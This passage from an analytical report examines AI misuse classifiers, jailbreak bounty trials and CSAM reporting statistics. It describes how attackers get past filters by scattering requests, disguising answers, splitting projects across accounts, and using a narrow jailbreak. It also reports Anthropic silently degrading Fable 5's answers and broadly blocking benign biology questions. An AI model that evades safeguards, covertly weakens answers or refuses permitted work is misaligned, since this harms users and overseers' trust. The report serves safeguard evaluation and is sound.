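Later attacks on the 2025 design exploited the separation between its two classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless text so the input classifier doesn't detect it. Obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. The exchange classifier can flag a hidden request when the model starts to reassemble it, and can use the request to interpret a disguised answer.

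Disguise also hurts the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But since one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

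The researchers then had people attack four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table of results, refusals are the share of ordinary traffic each system would block, and the last column shows computing use relative to the older pair of classifiers, which is set at 100.

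| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Refusals | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computing. Anthropic says it needs about 1% of the computing required to run Claude Opus 4.

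The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older pair, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap this large in favor of the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of similar ones. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between trials. The data support judging the request and answer together, but they don't establish which of the three newer systems is the hardest to break.

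The size of the drop in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, while the drop from the older pair in the table is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers scored requests in the background without blocking them, and it includes any harmful requests they caught.

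No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the two-stage cascade's bounty didn't find one for that system either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty produces no universal jailbreak, the result is evidence only about what its participants could do for the reward on offer, and better-equipped attackers may still succeed.

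### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts content by topic. In the design OpenAI described for GPT-5 in 2025, a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model compares the response with a list of threat categories and determines whether the user may see it. The categories separate help with weapons from high-risk dual-use work, such as modifying a virus, and from general explanations. The system covers the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer.

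Sorting requests by topic is easier than recognizing an attack, and a disguised request may still be recognizably about biology. But everything a virologist asks goes to the second stage, so the virologist's experience depends almost entirely on how accurate that stage is.

In 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the service pauses the text if the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, and a second check decides whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage therefore delays the user only briefly. The monitors also block some dual-use help that the model might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Organizations that OpenAI has vetted can apply for wider access.

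SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the safeguards with its own set of requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

Astra scored higher in OpenAI's own tests without the monitors, safely handling 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97% of dual-use requests. The two organizations used different requests and may have used different standards for what counts as safe, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. SecureBio also counted evasive answers as refusals, and noted in its earlier test that the answers a model does give vary in how dangerous they are. Still, a buyer or regulator should give more weight to a test whose questions the developer didn't choose.

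The 4.7% wrongful refusal rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the first is a share of biology requests and the second is a share of all traffic. If one request in 100 concerned biology of this kind, refusing 4.7% of them would add 0.047 percentage points to the refusal rate for all traffic. A service can therefore refuse very few requests overall and still refuse about one in 21 of a biologist's requests.

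Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked Astra's safeguards before its release. OpenAI let them see which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't see. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the four organizations spent or how many attempts they made, so nobody can compare their result with Anthropic's.

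Automated searches supplement the human attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model. For Astra, one measured part of the search took about 200,000 hours and used information hidden from outsiders, including the model's private reasoning. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company then addressed them.

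Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for their attacks. Other outside tests instead measure what a model knows. For one such test, reported in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biology filters. The result indicates how much harm the filters need to prevent, but not whether they can prevent it.

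### What open testing gains and reveals

An equivalent trial for child protection would invite hundreds of strangers to make a model produce abuse material. Any success could be a crime, and the material would be harmful in itself. Biology testers can work more safely by using target questions whose answers would not be dangerous to reveal. Anthropic did this, so a successful attack showed the weakness without releasing dangerous instructions. Researchers who test image hashes on celebrity portraits also use a stand-in, but a portrait resembles an abuse image much less than one technical biology question resembles another.

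Developers can still run some tests of child-safety behavior. OpenAI tested its models, without their outer filters, on difficult examples representative of real conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe output in 97.3% of the examples about sexual content involving minors, compared with 93.8% for GPT-5.5. These tests help OpenAI compare its own models, but they use a fixed set of examples and so can't adapt to a refusal the way a person can.

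Whether a classifier appears robust can depend on how hard testers try to defeat it. In the moderation study by Achara and Chhabra, translating a sentence into another language and back changed few of the tools' classifications, while paraphrasing it with a language model changed many. A tester who tried only translation would have called the tools robust. Paying outside testers by results gives them a reason to continue after the obvious methods fail.

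Open trials also give information to potential attackers. Anthropic described its system's design to the participants and told them which answers had passed. Even unsuccessful participants learn where the filter is strict, and some may keep what they find. A published description of an attack can help people who would never have discovered it themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what attackers can learn by withholding details. Anthropic leaves parts of its method out of the paper, and OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report. The broad types of attack are of little use to an attacker without working examples, but other companies can use them to decide what to test.

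AI companies can also fix a classifier more easily than platforms can replace a hash function. Once Anthropic knows about an attack, it can add similar examples to the training data. When PhotoDNA's code leaked, platforms couldn't make a similar fix, because changing the hash function means recomputing every hash on the shared lists from the original images. Open testing therefore makes more sense for AI filters, provided the company fixes the weakness before publishing.

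### Harm split into small pieces

Most of these trials measure whether an attack gets complete answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. An attacker could instead ask many smaller questions, none of them forbidden, and assemble the answers. Some participants in Anthropic's first trial broke tasks into innocent-looking parts, but the trial did not measure whether someone could complete a project with help spread over several weeks and accounts.

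OpenAI's account of cybersecurity threats includes users who combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". In biology, OpenAI is more concerned about persistent probing than about one bad answer, because it expects an attacker would need repeated help as problems arise. It therefore relies partly on making the process slow and risky for attackers. An account that keeps approaching the limits may get stricter filtering, an invitation to apply for vetted access or a ban.

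For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving the monitors more context on high-risk users and having the model refuse a wider range of their requests. However, an account is hard to identify as high-risk if each of its requests looks ordinary.

A grooming case usually gives a monitor more evidence than a technical project split across requests. The same two people usually talk in one thread, and their messages tend to progress toward sexual content or a meeting. The child or a parent may also report it. A split project may have no fixed order and may never become explicit, and there is no victim yet to report it. The user can also do the most revealing part offline.

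Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions and asks five from each of four accounts. Many biology students might also ask five such questions. The company could link the accounts through payment details or devices, but it would still have to distinguish the attacker from a doctoral student who asks all 20 in a year. Searching more history finds more harmful projects and more legitimate ones. Verifying users' identities would separate attackers from legitimate users better than another classifier could, although an approved user can misuse access and an attacker can steal an approved account.

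Linking requests to the same person is sometimes impossible. When another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, many people's requests may arrive through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may be unable to distinguish five people asking one question each from one person asking five.

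Splitting a project into separate questions takes expertise, because the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for, notice wrong answers and fit the results together. Most of these filters are meant to stop novices, who will find that hard. The tactic is more useful to a trained scientist, who needs less help and can phrase each question as routine work. A filter that does well against novices in a trial could therefore give much weaker protection against experts.

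Companies could test this directly by giving teams a harmless project of similar complexity, several accounts and a few weeks. The monitor would have to find those accounts among ordinary users working on related subjects. Companies should also report how many ordinary users it flagged, because a monitor that flagged everyone who asked about biology would find every team.

### Real misuse and patient attackers

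Nearly everyone in a red-team trial is an attacker, so the trial can estimate how often an attack succeeds but not how many people attack the real service. If 1% of serious attempts get through, the company should expect one success a year from 100 attempts and 1,000 from 100,000. The company can't estimate the number of attackers from the share of real traffic it flags either. A system that flags 0.05% of requests flags 500 in every million, and that count would be nearly the same whether one of the million requests was malicious or none were.

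Reviewers could read a sample of the flagged requests, but privacy agreements with business customers sometimes forbid it. Faulkner and colleagues tried using a second model to predict whether a filter's decision was correct, so that no person had to read the text. When the second model had access to the text, it identified correct and incorrect decisions with up to 84% accuracy for one filter, compared with 58% for trusting the filter. When it received only a scrambled fingerprint of the text, accuracy improved by about three points at most. Performance also varied widely between datasets, so the method can't yet give a reliable error rate for real traffic.

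A state or a well-funded group could also spend far more time on an attack than the participants in these trials did. The 1,700 hours spent on Anthropic's final system equal about ten months of full-time work for one person, or two months for a team of five. In the first trial, the $15,000 reward gave participants little reason to continue for months, and they could collect it once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

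A universal jailbreak could still exist even though 198,000 attempts found none. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 1 in 66,000. Someone who automated 1,000 attempts a day would make 66,000 in just over two months. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which could shorten the search.

On a live service, the company could close the attacker's accounts and retrain its classifiers during those months. OpenAI says it continues to run automated attacks after release and fixes the weaknesses they reveal. To measure whether such fixes keep up with attackers, a company would have to let an outside team attack the live service for months without telling the staff who respond to attacks which accounts belong to the testers.

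## What the reporting records show

In child protection, a flag often becomes a report that somebody outside the company has to read, whereas a trial with paid attackers ends once the monitor has flagged or missed the attack. NCMEC has received more than 226 million of these reports since it opened the CyberTipline, according to *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026). The counts are a poor measure of how much abuse there is, and about 5% of the reports in 2025 were false alarms from a single company.

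### What the annual totals count

The European Commission gives global totals of 31.9 million reports in 2022, 35.9 million in 2023 and 19.9 million in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million.

Reports fell by almost half in 2024 without a matching fall in abuse. Meta, which files more reports than any other company, says it had started "batching", or grouping copies of the same viral picture into one report (Meta, 2026). Some messaging services had also adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages, and stopped searching for abuse. In the EU, reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose. The annual total falls whether batching removes duplicates or encryption hides real cases.

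Changes in the law also affect the totals. The REPORT Act of 2024 required American companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the act and considers the new figure more realistic, so the increase is not evidence that trafficking itself grew twelvefold.

The number of reports also differs from the number of images, victims or offenders. Companies attached 61.8 million files to their 2025 reports, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. Only about half of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times.

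The number of suspects can be much smaller than the number of reports. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, wrote that the company later resubmitted reports with fuller details for 28,255 users. If these covered all of the year's reports, xAI had filed nearly five per user. Some of the people ordinary platforms report also aren't predators. Meta, for example, sometimes leaves an account open when a user seems to have shared abuse material to condemn it.

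Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, separates illegal, detected, reported and "uniquely actionable" incidents. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 illegal incidents, detects 600, files 900 reports because of duplicates, and gives the police 200 distinct cases they can pursue. The public usually sees only the number of reports. Batching could lower that number to 600 without affecting any case, while adding suspects' locations could give the police more cases to pursue without changing the number of reports.

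NCMEC publishes some information about the quality of reports. It classes a report as a referral if the report has enough information for the police to act, and as informational if it doesn't or if the image is viral. In 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the total of 21.3 million reports, probably because one report can go to several countries. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent, or one in 400. More than 10% of companies' reports had too little information to show where the offense took place.

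Police judge the reports more harshly. According to The Washington Times (2026), investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of the information needed to open a case. Officers gave feedback on some Snapchat reports and called over 80% of those inactionable. That figure may be too high, since officers might be more likely to send feedback on useless reports.

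### Amazon's million false reports

Before training its AI models, Amazon checks data from the public web against hashes of known CSAM. It set up a separate CyberTipline account, Amazon AI Services, to report what it finds. Amazon filed 30,759 reports through this account in 2024, or about 84 a day. In the first half of 2025, it filed more than 2,000 a day.

Amazon chose a wide threshold to miss as little as possible. This was reasonable for cleaning training data, but Amazon also reported everything it deleted to NCMEC, so its reports were based on a threshold suited to deletion.

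The public first heard about these reports in July 2025, when the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The next day the newspaper added a correction saying that the figure included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the corrected description was still wrong, because most of the reports concerned neither finished AI images nor attempts to make them. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) gave a slightly different half-year figure of 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. It called the rise alarming but did not explain what the reports contained.

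The misunderstanding lasted until January 2026, when Bloomberg published an investigation, which The Star carried as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon told the reporters that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. All were matches with known images of real victims, although the wide threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives".

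Amazon then had people review the matches, and Amazon (2026) reported the results in a letter to the US Senate that April. Of 1,098,047 reports filed in 2025, reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. They found the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) to be false, and Amazon retracted them. By then, people had interpreted the same number of reports as large numbers of AI-generated images, as a huge store of real abuse images in Amazon's data, and finally as mostly harmless pictures.

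Only one in 251 of Amazon's reports was correct. The false positive rate was still low, because Amazon had scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scan wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,800 harmless items. Confirmed CSAM made up less than 1 in 450,000 of the data, and at that prevalence even a small error rate can make most reports wrong. Low precision isn't inevitable, however, as Google's hash matching had a precision of about 99.5%. Amazon hasn't published its threshold or the size of its hash list, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to its false positives.

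Unlike the training-data scan, Amazon's photo storage service uses Thorn's matching software. People check each match before Amazon reports it. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Amazon as a whole filed 1,120,171 reports that year and now counts 26,500 of them as confirmed.

The false reports also inflated the national total. Without them, NCMEC would have received about 20.2 million reports in 2025, so they account for most of the apparent increase over 2024.

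### NCMEC's account and Amazon's

NCMEC's main complaint was that the reports were useless. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online. So NCMEC couldn't ask a website to remove it, and the police had no suspect. In a March 2026 letter, NCMEC said that none of the year's reports from Amazon AI Services had been actionable.

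Amazon replied that the data came from outside sources and that it didn't have the details needed for an actionable report. It said it had told NCMEC this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) reports that an Amazon representative also told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

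Amazon's explanation is only partly convincing. A scan of web data has no user to identify, so it is understandable that the reports didn't name a suspect. But a web address can be enough to get an image taken down, and after the matter became public, Amazon supplied the addresses it had for confirmed items. It could probably have supplied some of them from the start.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Amazon could have warned NCMEC that its reports would lack detail without mentioning that most of them were false. NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. NCMEC could hardly have discovered them alone, since the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, and only Amazon had the information needed to check them.

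Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports, blames both Amazon and NCMEC. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she argues that a few sentences from Amazon about the scan and its threshold would have prevented the confusion, and asks whether NCMEC pressed for an explanation when the volume jumped. The public record doesn't answer that question. The two had plenty of opportunity to talk, since Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

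### One checkbox with many meanings

The confusion was possible because the CyberTipline form has a single box labeled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical instructions define it as marking a file that the company believes contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies tick it for several quite different things:

- a new image that somebody made with AI
- a written request for such an image, even if the model refused
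- a known abuse image that a user uploaded as part of a prompt
- a known abuse image that a company found in its training data

A company can use a free-text box to explain which it means, but doesn't have to. NCMEC had known about the different uses since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff, yet it published the combined number that summer without a breakdown.

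NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of replacing its reporting system, and that the new system would take several years and allow more detail. It added that a better form wouldn't help if companies left it blank. This is true of companies that withhold information, but Amazon's software was already filling in the form, so a menu with the four options above would have required no extra effort from the company.

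Companies also often leave the box unticked when they report AI-generated images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, whereas companies had marked just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Some companies may not have recognized the images as artificial. Counting ticked boxes would have included a million reports unrelated to AI images and missed most of the AI images.

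The problem was still unresolved in June 2026, when US Senator Jon Ossoff, who was investigating AI's effects on children, wrote to NCMEC for data. The first request in his letter (Ossoff, 2026) was for a definition of a report with a "generative AI nexus".

### The other AI-related reports

NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. After the Senate began asking questions, it published a breakdown.

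| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
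| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Excluding Amazon's, the reports total at least 330,000. NCMEC can't classify 40% of them, so the true number in each category could be much higher. The 7,000 reports about generating or possessing AI-made CSAM are the closest to what newspaper readers thought the 485,000 reports were about.

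The correction of the Amazon story went too far in suggesting that everyone else filed few AI-related reports. In January, McNulty said those reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn took this as good news. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, but NCMEC's later breakdown lists 12,000 of those and hundreds of thousands of other AI-related reports. AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. If the 2024 figure includes Amazon's 30,759 reports, the number from everyone else grew about ninefold the following year.

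Some of this growth probably reflects new companies starting to report and existing ones searching harder. But evidence from outside the CyberTipline also points to a growing problem. The IWF, the British organization that finds and removes abuse images, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

### How many reports concern a crime in Europe

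NCMEC sends most reports abroad, and some European governments publish what happens next. The best figures come from Germany, where staff of the federal criminal police, the BKA, read the incoming reports. The BKA counted 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered 106,353 of them, or 52%, criminally relevant under German law, according to its joint statement with the interior ministry and the national commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A paper from the German parliament, Bundestag (2025), gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, about half of that year's total.

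The other half are not necessarily mistakes, since a report can lack criminal relevance without being a false match. The software may have correctly found a listed image that German law doesn't prohibit, or a real conversation that falls short of an offense. Sweden's authorities likewise told the Commission that not every report describes a crime under Swedish law. Critics of scanning often count such reports as errors. The campaigner Breyer, for instance, cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for an "actual error rate" of 50% to 75%.

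The German figures don't divide the rejected reports by cause. If the BKA's staff judged the reports correctly, false matches account for at most 48% of all reports, and the real share may be far lower. The cause may matter less to the person concerned, because the police have received a private photo or message either way. The 48% is therefore a fair measure of how often scanning sends lawful material to the police, but not of how often the software makes a mistake.

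Not all relevant reports become cases. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of reports Denmark received rose by 44%, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the number of cases it opened fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. The reports may have got worse, or the police may have had no more staff to handle them. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with low-priority NCMEC reports dating back to 2018, which suggests that capacity is at least part of the explanation there.

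Few reports lead the police to a child they hadn't already identified. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children on the basis of NCMEC reports. Ireland received 13,334 and identified 73 children. The other reports can still be useful. A suspect in Vienna may have uploaded pictures of a child whom police in another country found years ago, and stopping that suspect may protect other children.

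Differences between countries are hard to interpret because their records are inconsistent. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, but Poland told the Commission it had received 117. Belgium switched in 2024 from counting all reports to counting only actionable ones, so the drop in its count from 11,910 to 4,284 is not evidence of a change in crime or detection.

The newest data are also hard to interpret. The news article *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month after the EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning had lapsed, and concluded that the lapse had changed nothing. But Germany averaged about 17,000 reports a month in 2024, so the number could have fallen considerably and still exceeded 10,000.

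### Why companies send too much

American law punishes a company that knowingly fails to report CSAM. It doesn't specify what a report must contain, and a company faces no comparable penalty for sending too many reports, so a company that is unsure is safest filing one.

Filing reports without review also saves staff time. At one minute each, checking 1,098,047 matches takes about 18,300 hours, or nine years of work for one person. Amazon avoided this work in 2025 by reporting automatically, and had people review the matches only after the press and then the Senate had taken an interest.

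Other companies sent NCMEC material that had nothing to do with child abuse. TikTok routinely reported content showing adults and clothed children, and Discord reported gore and animal abuse. When NCMEC complained, TikTok reportedly answered that it had higher priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem. NCMEC and police staff had to sort through these reports, so the delay put very little burden on TikTok.

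The same incentive can produce reports with too little information. A company can comply with the law by sending a nearly empty report, and sending more of them makes it look more diligent. Only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr included any location in 2025, down from 35% a year earlier.

Public criticism seems to have changed this, at least for now. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC considered that all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm each match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its web address in the report. TikTok has greatly reduced the amount of irrelevant material it sends.

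Grassley's office has an interest in taking credit, and some of the changes came earlier. xAI, for example, had resubmitted its reports by January 10, after NCMEC complained to its sister company X Corp. Still, most of the companies made the changes within months, so the earlier failures probably had more to do with a lack of pressure than with technical difficulty.

### If AI companies had to report dangerous use

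A law that required AI companies to report users who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks could easily create the same incentive. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its final system. If the company reported every flag, it would file 500,000 reports a day, more than eight times the daily average the CyberTipline receives from all companies. Nearly all would concern students, scientists and other harmless users.

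The duty should therefore apply when a trained person at the company has read the exchange and considers it dangerous, not when software flags it. The company could still block requests based on a flag alone.

A report also has to include the evidence behind the company's conclusion. Meta uses software to estimate when a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. At first, its reports didn't explain the estimate well enough for police to persuade judges to authorize requests for more records. Meta now describes the technology, includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports, and flags cases where the software's estimate is the only evidence that the user is a minor. Police would have the same problem with a report that contained only a biology classifier's score of 0.97 for a user.

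The CyberTipline's failures suggest which fields an AI misuse report would need.

| Field | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| What the AI did: refused, answered, acted without a harmful request, or merely processed an uploaded file | One checkbox covered unrelated events |
| How the company detected the case, and how often reviewers confirm such flags | NCMEC couldn't tell that Amazon's matches were mostly false |
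| Whether a person reviewed it, and what that person concluded | Amazon and others filed without checking |
| The prompts and answers, with enough of the conversation to interpret them | Snapchat and Discord sent chat reports without essential details |
| The user's identity and profession, each marked as verified, claimed or inferred | Police couldn't use unexplained estimates of age |
| Time, internet address, port number and location | More than 10% of reports didn't show where the offense took place |
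| Severity and urgency, separate from the company's confidence | Minor cases competed with urgent ones |
| A case number shared by all reports about the same user or project | xAI filed several reports per user |
| Corrections and retractions | Amazon withdrew a year's reports only in 2026 |

The records include a port number because many customers of an internet provider can share one IP address, and the port number helps police work out whose device was involved. The case number may be even more useful for AI misuse than for CSAM, since an attacker can spread a project over many ordinary-looking requests.

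Report fields help only if the recipient's software handles them correctly. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for sexual messages to children without aggravating factors, so that these reports wouldn't go straight to the police task forces. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until January 2026, and fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports the task forces received by about 45%.

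More detailed reports also do more damage when they are wrong. Amazon's false reports wasted NCMEC's time but named nobody. If an AI company filed a million equally inaccurate reports with names, locations and conversations, it would expose a million innocent people to the police. Checking each case before reporting it is therefore more important when a law requires more personal detail.

A regulator could fine companies for false reports, but some would then probably not report doubtful cases that later proved serious. A milder remedy would be regular audits, in which each company has people review a random sample of its reports and publishes the share they confirm. At Amazon, reviewing a sample of 500 would have taken about one working day and found roughly two real cases, which would have revealed the problem before the company had filed a million reports.

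## What happened when AI companies deployed their filters

No central hub collects reports of AI misuse, so the public record consists mostly of what companies publish about their own filters. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account for Claude Fable 5. Within two months of launching the model, Anthropic had changed its safeguards after protests from researchers, an order from the US government and complaints about blocked biology questions.

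### The launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and notified the user. According to Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This figure is a block rate, the share of sessions in which a filter was triggered, rightly or wrongly. It sets a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, because even if every fallback was a mistake, the filters interrupted only about 5% of harmless sessions. Like any count of flags, it doesn't show how much misuse the filters caught.

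The flag rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests. If a typical session contained 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about one request in 390. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate for its earlier classifiers as a share of traffic, and those classifiers covered a much narrower range of topics, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

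A low average can also hide which users lose access, as with OpenAI's biology filters. Anthropic could truthfully report a rate under 5% even though a biologist could hardly use the model.

Anthropic expected something like this. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, because the new models could carry out real scientific tasks. In one test, they outperformed specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

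Under that rule, flagging a question about a blood test was correct because the question concerned biology, even though the person asking posed no danger. A company can therefore report a low false positive rate by defining the blocked category broadly. To judge the effect on users, outsiders need to know how many of the flagged requests the company would have been willing to answer.

Users complained soon after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, and one observer said Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the filters made but not how often they made them, because most people who get a slightly worse answer don't write about it.

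### Safeguards that users could not see

One set of safeguards worked without notifying users. Willison (2026) quoted a passage about them from Fable 5's 319-page system card. The passage covers requests for help building frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or the systems that train a model. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or slightly retraining it, rather than having the model refuse or fall back.

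Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up AI development, and that its terms of service would not stop the developers most willing to break them. It estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations produced 0.1% of all traffic, up to 30% of their requests would get a deliberately weakened answer, though the share would be lower if they were heavier users than average.

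Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic abandoned the policy after what Willison describes as widespread outrage among researchers.

According to the company, the trade-off was that people can probe a visible filter. Each notice shows them that a request crossed the boundary, so a visible filter needs a wider margin around the content it is meant to block, and it stops more harmless requests. A hidden filter can be narrower. The researchers who objected were in effect asking to be notified of false alarms, even if that meant having more of them.

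That is probably a good exchange. An engineer who gets a weakened answer without notice may trust it and build on it, which can do far more harm than a refusal. Hidden filters also deprive the company of complaints, one of its few sources of information about false positives. A company can keep a filter's workings secret without hiding that the filter has acted, as child protection has long done. Microsoft kept the PhotoDNA algorithm secret, but a user whose account Google suspends knows about the suspension and can appeal.

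### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Before launch, Anthropic's testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, and its bounty program had found none. The trouble came from a narrow jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The US government learned of the report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone three days after launching them.

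In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed the report and found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters had been blocking as a precaution.

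According to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris disputed that the prompt was a jailbreak. She argued that defense improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. It is hard for a filter to distinguish defenders from attackers because both start by asking where the flaw is.

The government had some reason to be cautious. A technique that gets a harmless task past a filter might also work for a dangerous one, and nobody could rule that out on the first day. But the shutdown also had drawbacks. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox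 browser, which it fixed in one release. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, thought the government had used export law because it wanted to block the models for everyone, including Americans.

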